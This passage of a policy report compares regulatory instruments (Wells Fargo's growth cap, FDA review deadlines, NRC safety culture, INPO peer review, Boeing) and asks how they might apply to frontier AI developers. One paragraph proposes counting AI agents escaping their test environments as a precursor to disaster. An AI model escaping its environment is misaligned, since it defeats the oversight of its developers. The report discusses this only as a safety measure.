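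### The Wells Fargo growth cap

Between 2011 and 2015, Wells Fargo employees opened roughly 1.5 million accounts that customers had not authorised. NPR, in a report carried by KAZU, blamed a "toxic high-pressure sales culture". In September 2016 two federal agencies and the Los Angeles City Attorney fined the bank $185 million, according to The WBK Firm's *The Federal Reserve Imposes Limits on a National Bank’s Growth*. That is about $123 per account. Further abuses then came to light in the bank's car loan and mortgage businesses.

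On 2 February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. It had never before capped a firm's overall growth. The Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) gives the reason: the bank had put growth first without managing its main risks, and reports of serious failures had not properly reached the board. The cap therefore restricted the very thing the bank had put ahead of its controls. (The Federal Aviation Administration later did something similar to Boeing's aircraft production.)

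Under the growth cap, Wells Fargo could still take deposits and make loans. The bank agreed to replace four directors within the year. The Federal Reserve made every current director sign the order and wrote to each of them that the board had failed to meet its expectations. The bank had 60 days to submit plans to improve the board's oversight and the control of compliance and operational risk. Wells Fargo (2018) explained that the cap would stay until the Federal Reserve had approved the plans and the bank had carried them out, with a third-party review.

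Wells Fargo underestimated what the order would cost. It expected the order to reduce its 2018 earnings by up to $400 million (NPR, 2018). In 2020 Banking Dive reported an estimate of $4 billion in missed profits. *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment* (Levitt) reported that the figure had passed $36 billion by February 2025, by one measure. *Unshackled Wells Fargo Fights to Regain Momentum Lost in Penalty Box* (The Daily Upside) cited a later Bloomberg estimate of $39 billion.

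Spread over the 88 months of the cap, $39 billion is about $440 million a month. In April 2018 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) announced that the same bank would pay a $1 billion penalty, half of it to another regulator. The cap cost the bank that much roughly every ten weeks, and the bank could not end the cap by paying a fixed sum.

Estimates like these depend on a guess about how fast the bank would have grown without the cap. The $4 billion figure is based on growth at the industry average, which may be too high for a bank in the middle of a scandal, but it also leaves out what the bank spent on its overhaul. The cap clearly restricted growth. *Wells Fargo’s seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead* calculated that other large American banks' assets grew by between 18.5 and 141.8 per cent while the cap lasted, and Wells Fargo's barely grew.

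The asset cap on Wells Fargo also hurt customers. It limited how much the bank could lend during the pandemic, according to InvestmentNews' *Wells Fargo asset cap has hit bank hard*. The bank's net interest income fell by 18 per cent in the second quarter of 2020, and its finance chief estimated that the drop might have been half as large without the cap.

Seven years is a surprisingly long time given the stakes. It took that long partly because the order required working controls rather than a promise to build them, so each stage had to wait for the one before. Sloan pushed back the expected end date and then resigned, and the bank stopped predicting one. His successor, Charles Scharf, began with a review of the whole business. Banking Dive reported that the Federal Reserve did not approve the overhaul plan until years after the order. The bank then had to carry out the plan and submit to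 the outside review.

Regulators also kept finding new faults. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued its *Consent Order* (2021) over the way Wells Fargo handled borrowers who were struggling to repay. The CFPB (2022) issued another order in December 2022. Some of these faults may have predated the cap, and better controls can bring old problems to light. Still, a penalty of several billion dollars a year did not get the bank's controls fixed quickly. The public record does not show whether this was because controls in a company of that size take years to rebuild or because the Federal Reserve was slow to accept that the bank had done enough.

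The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted the cap on 3 June 2025, after its own assessment and the outside reviews. Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Asset Cap Lifted by Fed, Paving Way for Growth* (2025) reported that the announcement sent the bank's shares up sharply. The rest of the 2018 order stayed in force until 5 March 2026, when the Federal Reserve (2026) found that the improvements had made the bank's risk management effective. It said the work had "spanned nearly a decade". Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee responded to the lifting of the cap with a letter listing the bank's other penalties, including a $35 million fine for failing to act in the best interest of investment clients.

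This case involves only one bank, with no similar bank for comparison, so it can't show how well growth caps work in general. Unauthorised accounts are common and can be counted, so a figure for customer harm before and after the cap would be informative. The Federal Reserve's announcements instead describe the bank's governance and controls. They are good evidence that the bank rebuilt its internal systems, but only indirect evidence that customers are safer.

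### Drug approvals under a deadline

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews new medicines to deadlines, whereas the Federal Reserve had no deadline for deciding that Wells Fargo had done enough. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that fund extra FDA reviewers, and in return the agency aims to decide on time. By 2008 its target was to decide 90 per cent of applications within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. The average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

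In 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to prove dangerous later. In their data, the FDA withdrew or gave a "black box" warning, its most serious kind, to 14 per cent of the drugs approved near the deadline and 3 per cent of the others. The FDA could not reproduce these numbers and pointed out mistakes in the data.

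Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five warnings, but said the FDA's own records had missed many more. His corrected rates were 15 per cent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 per cent of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The ratio between the two rates fell from nearly five to three. These rates represent only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few classification errors can change the result considerably.

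The two sides also disagreed about which drugs belonged in the first group. An FDA official said that the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. In the corrected study, only 28 per cent did. The two sides may have defined "just before" differently.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied a longer period and more kinds of safety problem. They again found that approvals clustered before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more safety problems afterwards. Records of the FDA's advisory committees suggested that the stage of review that suffered most was the last, when officials settle the label warnings and the plans for managing risks.

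Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli rejected this in *Time Enough for Safety*. They wrote that the data set still contained clear errors and that the analysis omitted obvious alternative explanations. For example, a drug with a difficult safety question may take longer to review, and so reach the deadline, without anyone rushing. When they corrected the data and allowed for such factors, the link was no longer statistically significant. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had an interest in the answer, but that does not make the criticism wrong.

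In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) looked instead at dates on which no rule requires a decision. Across the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, regulators granted 18.6 per cent of all approvals in December, about two and a half times the average for the other months. Approvals also rose at the end of each month. They rose before Thanksgiving only in the United States and before Lunar New Year only in Asia, which suggests that officials were finishing pending work before a holiday.

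Drugs approved in these busy periods had more reported adverse effects, including deaths. Cohen and colleagues found no sign that these drugs were more complex, or that companies timed their applications to benefit. They roughly estimated that rushed reviews caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. Reports of adverse effects are an imperfect measure, since popular drugs get more reports. Cohen and colleagues also could not observe how many patients benefited from getting a drug sooner, so a faster review might do more good than harm if regulators are usually too strict.

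The link to formal deadlines is still disputed, but the holiday pattern strongly suggests that time pressure affects reviewers. Carpenter and colleagues explain that it might push them towards approval because a missed deadline is obvious at once and may hurt the agency's funding, whereas a poor decision may take years to show, if it ever does. Critics of the NRC describe the opposite bias, towards delay. A deadline with funding at stake can replace that bias with one towards approval, so the new 18-month limit on reactor decisions is worth watching.

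These studies compare approvals made under more and less time pressure, all through the same approval gate, so they do not measure the value of the gate itself. The FDA approves about 60 per cent of the new drug applications it receives, and nobody knows how much harm the drugs in the rest would have done. An AI regulator would probably face more time pressure than the FDA, because a frontier model could be out of date before it went on sale if its review took ten months, the FDA's standard target.

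### From common harms to rare ones

Injuries, bad loans and drug warnings happen often enough to count, but an AI catastrophe may never happen at all. That makes the effect of a rule on catastrophes almost impossible to measure directly. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of five developers has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in any year. If each year is independent, the chance that ten years pass without one is

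(1 − 0.01)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

Suppose a law halves the yearly risk. The chance of a decade without disaster rises to (1 − 0.005)⁵⁰, or about 0.78. With or without the law, the most likely outcome is no disaster. A person who initially thought the law had a 50 per cent chance of working should raise that estimate only to 56 per cent after ten years without one.

Confirming a small effect takes a lot of data. If 0.8 injuries is 4 per cent of the total, the average workplace in the OSHA trial had about 20 serious injuries in four years. The whole sample had about 265,000, which was still not quite enough to confirm the effect. A lottery among frontier developers would also reveal little, because each group would have only two or three companies, and these would differ in too many other ways.

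Researchers can instead count smaller events that might lead to a disaster, such as an AI agent escaping from its test environment. This works if the small events and the large one have the same causes. A developer whose agents escape less often has probably reduced the risk that one escapes and does enormous damage. But counting escapes is little help in judging whether someone could use a model to make a biological weapon, which might take only one user and no earlier incident. The draft by Delis and colleagues and the case of Davis-Besse, which the NRC had rated a good performer, are both reasons to be cautious about relying on such indicators.

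Another approach is to measure conduct, as Johnson did when he looked at compliance as well as injuries. An evaluator could record whether a developer ran the required tests, how often it held a model back after a bad result, and for how long. That would show whether a rule changed release decisions, which is easier to establish than whether it prevented a disaster. Any safety benefit would still depend on whether the tests covered the right dangers.

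### Speed, size and evasion

| Instrument | Speed | Measured effect | Ways around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random inspection | Average effect over four years | 3 to 4 per cent fewer serious injuries in the larger trial | Hide hazards, or record fewer injuries |
| Publicity for a fine | One release reaches many firms at once | 73 per cent better compliance at other workplaces | Bargain the fine below the threshold |
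| Formal order to a bank | No change in the first year in Italy | Fewer risky assets and bad loans, but no more capital | Lobby, or improve the ratio without reducing the danger |
| Growth cap | Limits growth at once; repairs took over seven years | About $39 billion in lost profit; effect on customers unmeasured | Earn more from business that needs few assets |
| Approval gate | Acts before the first sale | About 40 per cent of US drug applications fail; lives saved unmeasured | Press the regulator to decide quickly |

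The percentages can't be used to rank the instruments, because they measure different things. Compliance can improve a lot while injuries fall only a little if many violations are minor.

Growth caps and approval gates are the hardest of these instruments to ignore, because a regulator can see from a balance sheet whether a bank has grown, and anyone can see whether an unapproved drug is on sale. The evidence that they work is weaker, though, because no government has assigned them at random, and it would be hard to justify doing so. The evidence for inspections is good, but a company can defeat an inspection by concealing the fault.

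Growth caps and approval gates also shift the dispute to whether the regulator should lift them. Wells Fargo could not evade its cap, so its best course was to convince the Federal Reserve that its controls worked, and the Federal Reserve needed outside reviewers to check. Drug companies similarly put their effort into persuading the FDA. Both regulators rely on evidence that comes largely from the company, and only someone with access to the underlying records can tell whether the problem has been fixed.

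## Can a regulator require a safety culture?

The Federal Reserve could check, with outside help, whether Wells Fargo's new controls worked before it lifted the bank's growth cap. It is harder to check whether people will put safety first when doing so costs money. The NRC has struggled with this problem at American reactors for decades. It decided not to make a good safety culture a legal duty, but its inspectors look for signs of a bad one during other inspections.

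### Why the NRC chose an expectation

For a long time the NRC believed that it should regulate "power plants not people", according to a history published by the American Nuclear Society, a professional association. Officials feared that if they interfered in how a utility ran its business, the utility would stop feeling responsible for safety. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and mishaps at other plants changed their minds. The agency began to examine management as well as equipment, and it paid social scientists to find an objective way to judge a plant's culture. Its relations with the industry became highly adversarial.

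The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) was a compromise. It defines nuclear safety culture as the values and behaviour that result when leaders and staff commit "to emphasize safety over competing goals", and it lists nine traits of such a culture. Leaders show their commitment to safety in their decisions, people find and fix problems promptly, everyone takes personal responsibility for safety, and managers plan work so that it stays safe. The organisation keeps learning, staff can raise concerns without fear, communication stays focused on safety, and people trust and respect one another. The ninth trait is a questioning attitude, which the Commission added to address complacency.

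An owner cannot legally violate this policy, because it is not a rule. When members of the public asked how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would enforce it, the agency replied that a policy statement was more effective than a regulation for engaging the industry. It also wrote that it had not developed the traits for use in inspections. It said it would monitor companies' performance, but that their values were their own responsibility.

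In *NRC and Safety Culture*, Lochbaum (2014) wrote scornfully that the NRC had officially declared good safety cultures "swell" and important without taking any steps to require them. He was right that they were not a legal requirement, but it is hard to see how the NRC could have turned its list of safety-culture traits into a rule. An inspector can't easily tell whether trust still permeates an organisation. A company accused of a poor questioning attitude could respond with a training course on the subject, so a binding rule would probably have led to more courses.

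### Looking for culture in ordinary faults

The NRC starts with faults that inspectors can see. For example, if a worker carries out maintenance without an approved work order, the inspector records the fault, then decides whether some aspect of the plant's culture, such as careless planning of work, was a significant cause. If the same theme keeps appearing for 18 months, the NRC may ask the owner to assess its own safety culture.

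The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) demands more of plant owners as a plant's performance gets worse, according to the agency's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. If an owner fails to see that its culture contributed to a serious problem, the NRC may ask for an independent assessment. When a plant has several serious failings or repeats them, the agency expects a third-party assessment and also conducts its own. No regulation requires culture assessments at plants that are doing well, though owners conduct them voluntarily. The NRC tightened this system after Davis-Besse.

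So the NRC punishes a bad culture only indirectly. Poor performance leads to questions about culture, and an owner who answers them badly gets more inspections. This avoids having to prove what anyone was thinking, but it works only if a weak culture produces small faults before a large one and inspectors record the small ones.

Inspectors may soon record fewer minor findings. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) voted on 25 March 2026 for a leaner inspection programme. Together with other changes made in 2025 or still proposed, it cuts routine inspection hours by 38 per cent, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The backgrounder justifies the cut by the industry's improved performance. The law firm Morgan Lewis' note *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) expects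 fewer documented findings of very low safety significance. NRC staff have also recommended simplifying the programme that links findings to culture. These changes may be sensible if the minor findings were a waste of time, but they leave inspectors with less evidence for recognising a pattern.

The NRC also gets information from workers. It receives about 300 allegations in a typical year, some 70 per cent of them from current or former employees and contractors, and has historically been able to substantiate about one in five. This rate is low, but each confirmed allegation may concern something an inspector would never have seen.

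### Why plant owners listen to one another

American nuclear utilities also inspect each other through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded in December 1979, nine months after Three Mile Island. The fullest short description of how INPO works is in the report of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which wanted to know whether oil companies could copy it.

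At the time of that report, INPO inspected each of 66 sites every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for up to two years, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks at the site and several more on preparation and review. INPO discouraged its teams from using checklists because it did not want plants to tick boxes.

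Each site then received a grade from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). At a yearly conference, INPO's president took the chief executives of all 26 utilities into a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had earned a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 would trigger a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), an INPO executive explained that when inspectors find a large enough gap in a plant's performance, INPO documents the gap and its causes as an "area for improvement" and works with the plant to close it.

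INPO is not a government agency and cannot fine anyone. The political scientist Joseph Rees offers one explanation for its influence in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which describes a surprising success for self-regulation among companies that had learned from Three Mile Island that an accident at one plant could ruin them all. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits the chief executives' involvement and the harsh but private reviews, rather than federal authority or penalties. The chairman of one utility told the magazine that he always knew what was going on at his two nuclear reactors, but knew less about two of his coal units.

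Money and federal authority probably matter more than this suggests. The industry's mutual insurer charges lower premiums to sites with top INPO grades. An owner that left INPO would have to prove to the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and might lose its coverage. INPO also tells the NRC about serious problems at particular plants.

Peach Bottom is a good test because INPO knew about the trouble there early. From December 1984 its inspectors reported widespread safety problems, including employees asleep at work. INPO sent letters, held meetings and scheduled more inspections, but the owner's response did not satisfy it. The plant kept running until the NRC ordered it closed in March 1987. A panel that INPO convened then condemned the owner's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. Peer pressure had failed for more than two years, and it helped to change the company's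 leadership only after a binding order had stopped the company's income.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling concluded that INPO appears to have improved safety. Emergency shutdowns have become much rarer since the 1980s, and a measure of radiation accidents fell to a sixth of its earlier level. INPO cannot take all the credit, because the NRC's rules, the equipment and the operators' experience changed over the same years. Every American plant belonged to INPO, so there was no outside group to compare them with. INPO's peer review also did not prevent the hole in Davis-Besse's reactor lid.

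AI developers are hostages of each other in Rees's sense, as Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus. But they also compete, whereas most utilities in 1979 were local monopolies and could admit an engineer from another state without risking their customers. A reviewer from OpenAI who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn things of great value to OpenAI. The other difficulty is that INPO keeps its grades private, which encourages frankness among executives but leaves the public unable to tell a strict reviewer from a lenient one.

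### Do better survey scores go with safer plants?

In *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) tested whether workers' opinions of their plant's safety culture matched its performance. In the summer of 2010 INPO invited 6,333 randomly chosen people at nuclear plants to answer a survey, and 2,876 gave usable replies, from 63 sites, or 97 per cent of those in the country. They rated statements such as "nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" from 1 to 7. The researchers averaged the answers at each site and compared the averages with 11 measures of performance in 2010 and again in 2011.

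Each comparison is a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. A negative correlation means that plants with higher scores tended to have fewer problems, and 0 means no linear relationship. The correlation between the overall score and unplanned emergency shutdowns in 2010 was −0.37. Squaring this shows that about 14 per cent of the variation in shutdowns between plants was associated with their scores.

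| Measure | Correlation in 2010 | Correlation in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Allegations to the NRC | −0.21 (not significant) | −0.36 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Human error rate | −0.36 | −0.22 (not significant) |
| Lost output from unplanned events | −0.11 (not significant) | −0.31 |
| Workplace accident rate | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.25 (not significant) |

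Of the 22 correlations with the overall score, 13 were statistically significant, ranging from −0.26 to −0.45. Chance alone would produce about one, so the scores measure something real. The workplace accident rate, perhaps the most familiar measure of safety, showed no significant link in either year. This is a difficulty for the idea of safety culture, although accidents were rare at these plants, which makes a link hard to detect.

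None of this shows that a better culture makes a plant safer. Workers at a plant with two recent emergency shutdowns may think less of its culture because of the shutdowns. A company with more money might both train its people and maintain its equipment better. Some of the performance measures were inspectors' judgements that a weakness related to culture had caused a fault, so the results may partly reflect workers and inspectors noticing the same things. The 2011 figures are slightly stronger evidence because the survey came first, but a plant with problems in 2010 was likely to have some in 2011 too. Morrow and colleagues, who worked for the NRC and INPO, called their findings exploratory and wrote that only repeated surveys over several years could begin to establish cause.

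Almost everybody thinks well of their own attitude, so statements in the survey about personal responsibility, such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", averaged 6.54 out of 7 and had little connection with how plants performed. Questions about whether colleagues notice and report problems were much more informative, and a low score on them went with more allegations to the NRC in both years. Nothing depended on the answers in 2010, but if a regulation made a licence depend on them, managers would have a reason to tell staff what to say.

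### Boeing's promise and its factory

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tried to improve Boeing's habits through a settlement. In December 2015, Boeing resolved a number of enforcement cases by paying $12 million and agreeing, among other things, to set up a safety management system. The FAA could collect up to $24 million more over the next five years if Boeing did not meet its commitments.

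Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX airliners crashed while this agreement was in force, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight control software acted on faulty readings from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Before the first crash, Boeing had not told pilots that the software existed. A committee of the House of Representatives later blamed pressure to compete with Airbus, among other causes. It also published a 2016 internal Boeing survey of employees who approved designs on the FAA's behalf. Of those who replied, 39 per cent perceived undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing therefore had a useful measure of its culture almost two years before the first crash, but having it did not prevent either crash.

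In February 2021 the FAA collected $5.4 million of the deferred penalties because it found that Boeing had missed some of its targets and that some managers had not given enough priority to complying with the rules. The $5.4 million was less than a quarter of what the agreement allowed, and less than the price of one aircraft. The FAA's 20-month grounding of the MAX cost Boeing many billions. If the deferred penalty was meant to make executives care about the promise, it was far too small.

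On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an almost new 737 MAX as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Federal investigators found that four bolts were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel to repair nearby rivets, and nobody had made the record that the company's own procedures required, so no inspector knew there was anything to check.

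An expert panel that Congress had ordered after the crashes reported the following month. It had begun work well before the door accident, read thousands of pages of documents and interviewed more than 250 people. Boeing's written safety management system followed the accepted international framework, but many employees could not explain how it applied to their work, and its procedures kept changing. The panel found a "disconnect" between what senior managers believed about the safety culture and what other staff told the panel. Many employees did not know which channel to use for a concern, and some doubted that reports would stay confidential. Boeing managers could still retaliate against the people who checked aircraft for the FAA, because the managers had influence over their pay and careers.

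Boeing's safety management system may have been too new, since large companies take years to change, as Wells Fargo did, but Boeing had promised it more than eight years earlier. The documents were sound, but the workers who removed the panel did not follow the procedure. The FAA has nevertheless made safety management systems compulsory for large aircraft manufacturers, under a rule it published in 2024. Inspectors can compare a compulsory system with what happens in the factory, but Boeing's experience gives little reason to expect any further benefit.

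The FAA's other response, in January 2024, was to cap Boeing's production of the 737 MAX at 38 a month. It also sent more inspectors to the factories and began to track measures such as hours of rework and jobs left unfinished when an aircraft moved down the line. In October 2025 it raised the cap to 42. For much of the time in between, Boeing was building fewer than 38 a month anyway, partly because of a strike and partly because it had slowed the line to improve quality, so the cap may have had little effect at first. It mattered more once the factory could build faster, because Boeing then had to show inspectors better work to get the FAA's agreement to a higher rate.

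Staff were still under pressure when the panel was finishing its report. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for hundreds of violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that in one case a Boeing employee pressed a colleague who acted for the FAA to approve an aircraft, even though the colleague had judged that it did not meet the standards, so that the company could deliver it on time. An inspector can prove a culture problem like this because there was a named aircraft, a recorded judgement and a delivery date.

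### When the law requires a plan or a checklist

Boeing is a single, unusual company, but the economist Lori Bennear (2007) studied compulsory planning at about 31,000 manufacturing plants. During the 1990s, 14 American states passed laws that made factories examine how they used toxic chemicals and write plans to reduce them. The states generally did not tell a factory what to put in its plan or make it carry the plan out. Compared with plants in other states, those that had to plan cut their toxic releases by roughly 30 per cent more and were more likely to change their processes to avoid creating waste. The advantage faded after about six years.

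That is a large effect for a law that required only planning. The factories reported their own releases, so some of the reduction may not have been real, and states that passed such laws may have put other pressure on polluters. A third explanation, more relevant to AI, is that toxic chemicals cost money to buy and dispose of, so a manager who had to study them could find savings. Once a factory had found the cheap improvements, planning would have achieved little more, which would explain why the effect faded. An AI developer required to write a plan might similarly find a cheap safeguard it had overlooked, but there is no reason to think that planning alone would make it give up eight weeks of revenue.

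Surgical checklists show how much a practice's results depend on the way people adopt it. Haynes and colleagues (2009) studied a 19-item checklist. Staff paused before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient left the operating theatre to make checks such as confirming the patient's identity and counting the instruments. At eight hospitals around the world, deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent of patients and complications from 11 to 7 per cent after staff began using the checklist. The hospitals had volunteered, each had a local team to introduce the checklist, and the study had no comparison group.

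Ontario then made hospitals publish how often they used a checklist, and the hospitals reported rates close to 100 per cent. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. Deaths went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and complications from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, but neither change was statistically significant. After adjustment for differences between patients, the results rule out the halving of deaths that the first study suggested. They don't prove that checklists are useless, because they are consistent with anything from a fifth fewer deaths to slightly more.

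One plausible reason is that many surgical teams in Ontario filled in the checklist without having the conversation it was meant to prompt. A later study in South Carolina fits this explanation. Fourteen hospitals there completed a voluntary programme that trained teams to use the checklist, and deaths after surgery fell at those hospitals but not at the others. Hospitals that finish a voluntary programme are probably better managed in other ways, so the checklist may not explain all of the difference. The near-perfect compliance rates in Ontario are the clearer warning, because a regulator that looked only at them would have judged the checklist a success.

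### Risk culture at AI developers

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the closest thing to a culture requirement for AI developers. In its safety chapter, signatories promise to promote a healthy risk culture. The Code gives examples of signs that a company has one. The company's leaders explain its safety framework to staff, people can challenge decisions about risk, and those who assess risks have enough independence and no incentive to play them down. Staff say in anonymous surveys that they feel able to raise concerns, they use the internal channels, and the company acts on what they report. The company also reminds staff of its whistleblower policy every year and does not retaliate against anyone who takes a well-founded concern to the authorities.

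The Code's examples go further than the NRC's traits because several of them leave evidence. But a company does not have to satisfy all of them, and the Code sets no minimum survey score. Morrow and colleagues point out that nobody has established such a threshold even for nuclear plants, where researchers have far more data.

Protection for whistleblowers is more definite. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees whose work concerns serious safety risks if they report a substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law, to the authorities or to someone senior in the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, update the person who made the report every month on the investigation, and inform directors and officers every quarter. From 2027 the Attorney General will publish anonymised information about such reports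 each year. The EU's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but it is unclear how much it would help an engineer employed in San Francisco.

California's special protection does not cover every employee. A salesperson or an engineer in another department who learned of a hidden danger would have to rely on general employment law. Retaliation may also be hard to prove in a company where people change projects every few months.

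Such protection is worth having because AI developers have discouraged criticism before. In May 2024 it became public that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to disparage the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and released former staff from the terms. That same month Jan Leike, who had co-led its work on controlling future AI systems, resigned and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". This was one person's view, formed in a dispute over resources. The agreements are better evidence because anyone who read them could see whom they barred from criticising the company.

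There is still little research on culture inside AI companies. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for stricter control of AI, graded seven developers with the help of outside experts. The reviewers relied mainly on public documents and answers from the companies. They found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and they gave no company an overall grade above C+. A review like this can show what a company is willing to publish, but not whether a tester who reported a bad result was kept out of later meetings about the launch. No survey of AI developers' staff comparable to the one at nuclear plants is known to exist.

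### What an inspector could check

An inspector with access to a developer's records could learn a lot without judging anyone's values. The table lists possible evidence, based on what happened in the older industries, and how a company could fake it.

| Indicator | What to examine | How a company could put on a show |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns that staff raise | Dates of each report and decision, and what changed afterwards | Close reports quickly and fix nothing |
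| Freedom to speak | Exit contracts, and the later pay and duties of people who objected | Publish a policy and settle complaints privately |
| Staff survey | Raw answers, from a random sample that an outsider chose | Coach staff, or ask them about their own attitudes |
| Launch decisions | Test results, minutes and the original timetable | Plan a late date, then announce a delay |
| Bonuses | The formula, and what it paid after a launch slipped | Add a safety target that everybody meets |
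| Training and speeches | Little beyond attendance | Hold more of them |

The number of reports workers make is hard to interpret. Many allegations to a regulator may mean that workers have given up on telling their managers, but an AI developer might have no reports because its staff are content or because they are afraid to speak up. Comparing internal reports with external ones would help, as would interviewing people who recently left.

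The launch records are probably the hardest to fake, provided the inspector chooses the releases and the company cannot edit the files afterwards. An inspector could pick three launches at random, find the most worrying test result for each, and trace it through the company's messages to the person who made the release decision. If the company never changed a launch date, removed a feature or added a safeguard because of these results, the inspector would have good reason to doubt what it says about its culture.

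## Which binding instruments could be applied to frontier AI?

No US federal law authorizes an inspector to trace a bad test result through an AI developer's files. Several people, including the heads of some developers, have proposed laws that would do so or would let a regulator block a model's release, but Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026. The main federal policy on new models is still the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, which makes companies' cooperation voluntary.

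### What the June 2026 order allows

Under the order, the government asks for up to 30 days of early access, but only to "covered frontier models", which agencies are to identify through classified tests of cyber capability. The director of the National Security Agency makes the final decision on which models qualify, according to Mondaq. Developers and officials can also agree on trusted partners who will receive a model early to help protect critical infrastructure. The order does not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

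*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that some officials had publicly compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI". The White House invited AI executives to a signing in late May, then cancelled it after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks objected. A leaked draft would have given the government up to 90 days with each model, while companies wanted 14, according to The Straits Times' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*. Senator Mark Warner, who had seen a draft, called the final order "watered-down". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent denied this at a Senate hearing, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026).

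Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying a release, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. He also understood the order to cover only models with a marked advance in cyber capability, such as Mythos, not routine updates. If he is right, the order gives officials warning and some time to prepare defences but will seldom change a release date.

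The clause against licensing limits only what agencies can do under this order. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export law to require a licence for Fable 5, and Congress can still pass a licensing law.

### The self-regulatory body that stalled

The export controls made the industry want something more predictable. A lobbyist for a trade group representing leading AI companies spoke of a "real need for a formal process", according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

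In July the administration considered an AI regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for the brokerage firms that fund it, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, so expulsion can end a firm's business. Bessent helped develop the AI proposal, and the White House chief of staff was reviewing it, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

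Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, had published a similar plan a few days earlier. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the new body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later a condition of deployment in the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Sam Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the plan.

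In its final form, Hassabis's proposed body would have to approve models before release. FINRA's authority rests on an act of Congress, and the AI body would probably need one too before it could keep a model off the market. The administration circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In the autumn the White House instead produced the voluntary Accord and the Super Intelligence Force. Warner welcomed the appointment of the Force's leader but said nobody knew whether he would have authority to review models, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*.

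FINRA would be hard to copy even with a statute. It oversees more than 3,000 firms, so it can expel one without losing much of its income. An AI body might have six important members, and each would provide a large part of its budget and much of its expertise.

### Licences for developers and approval for models

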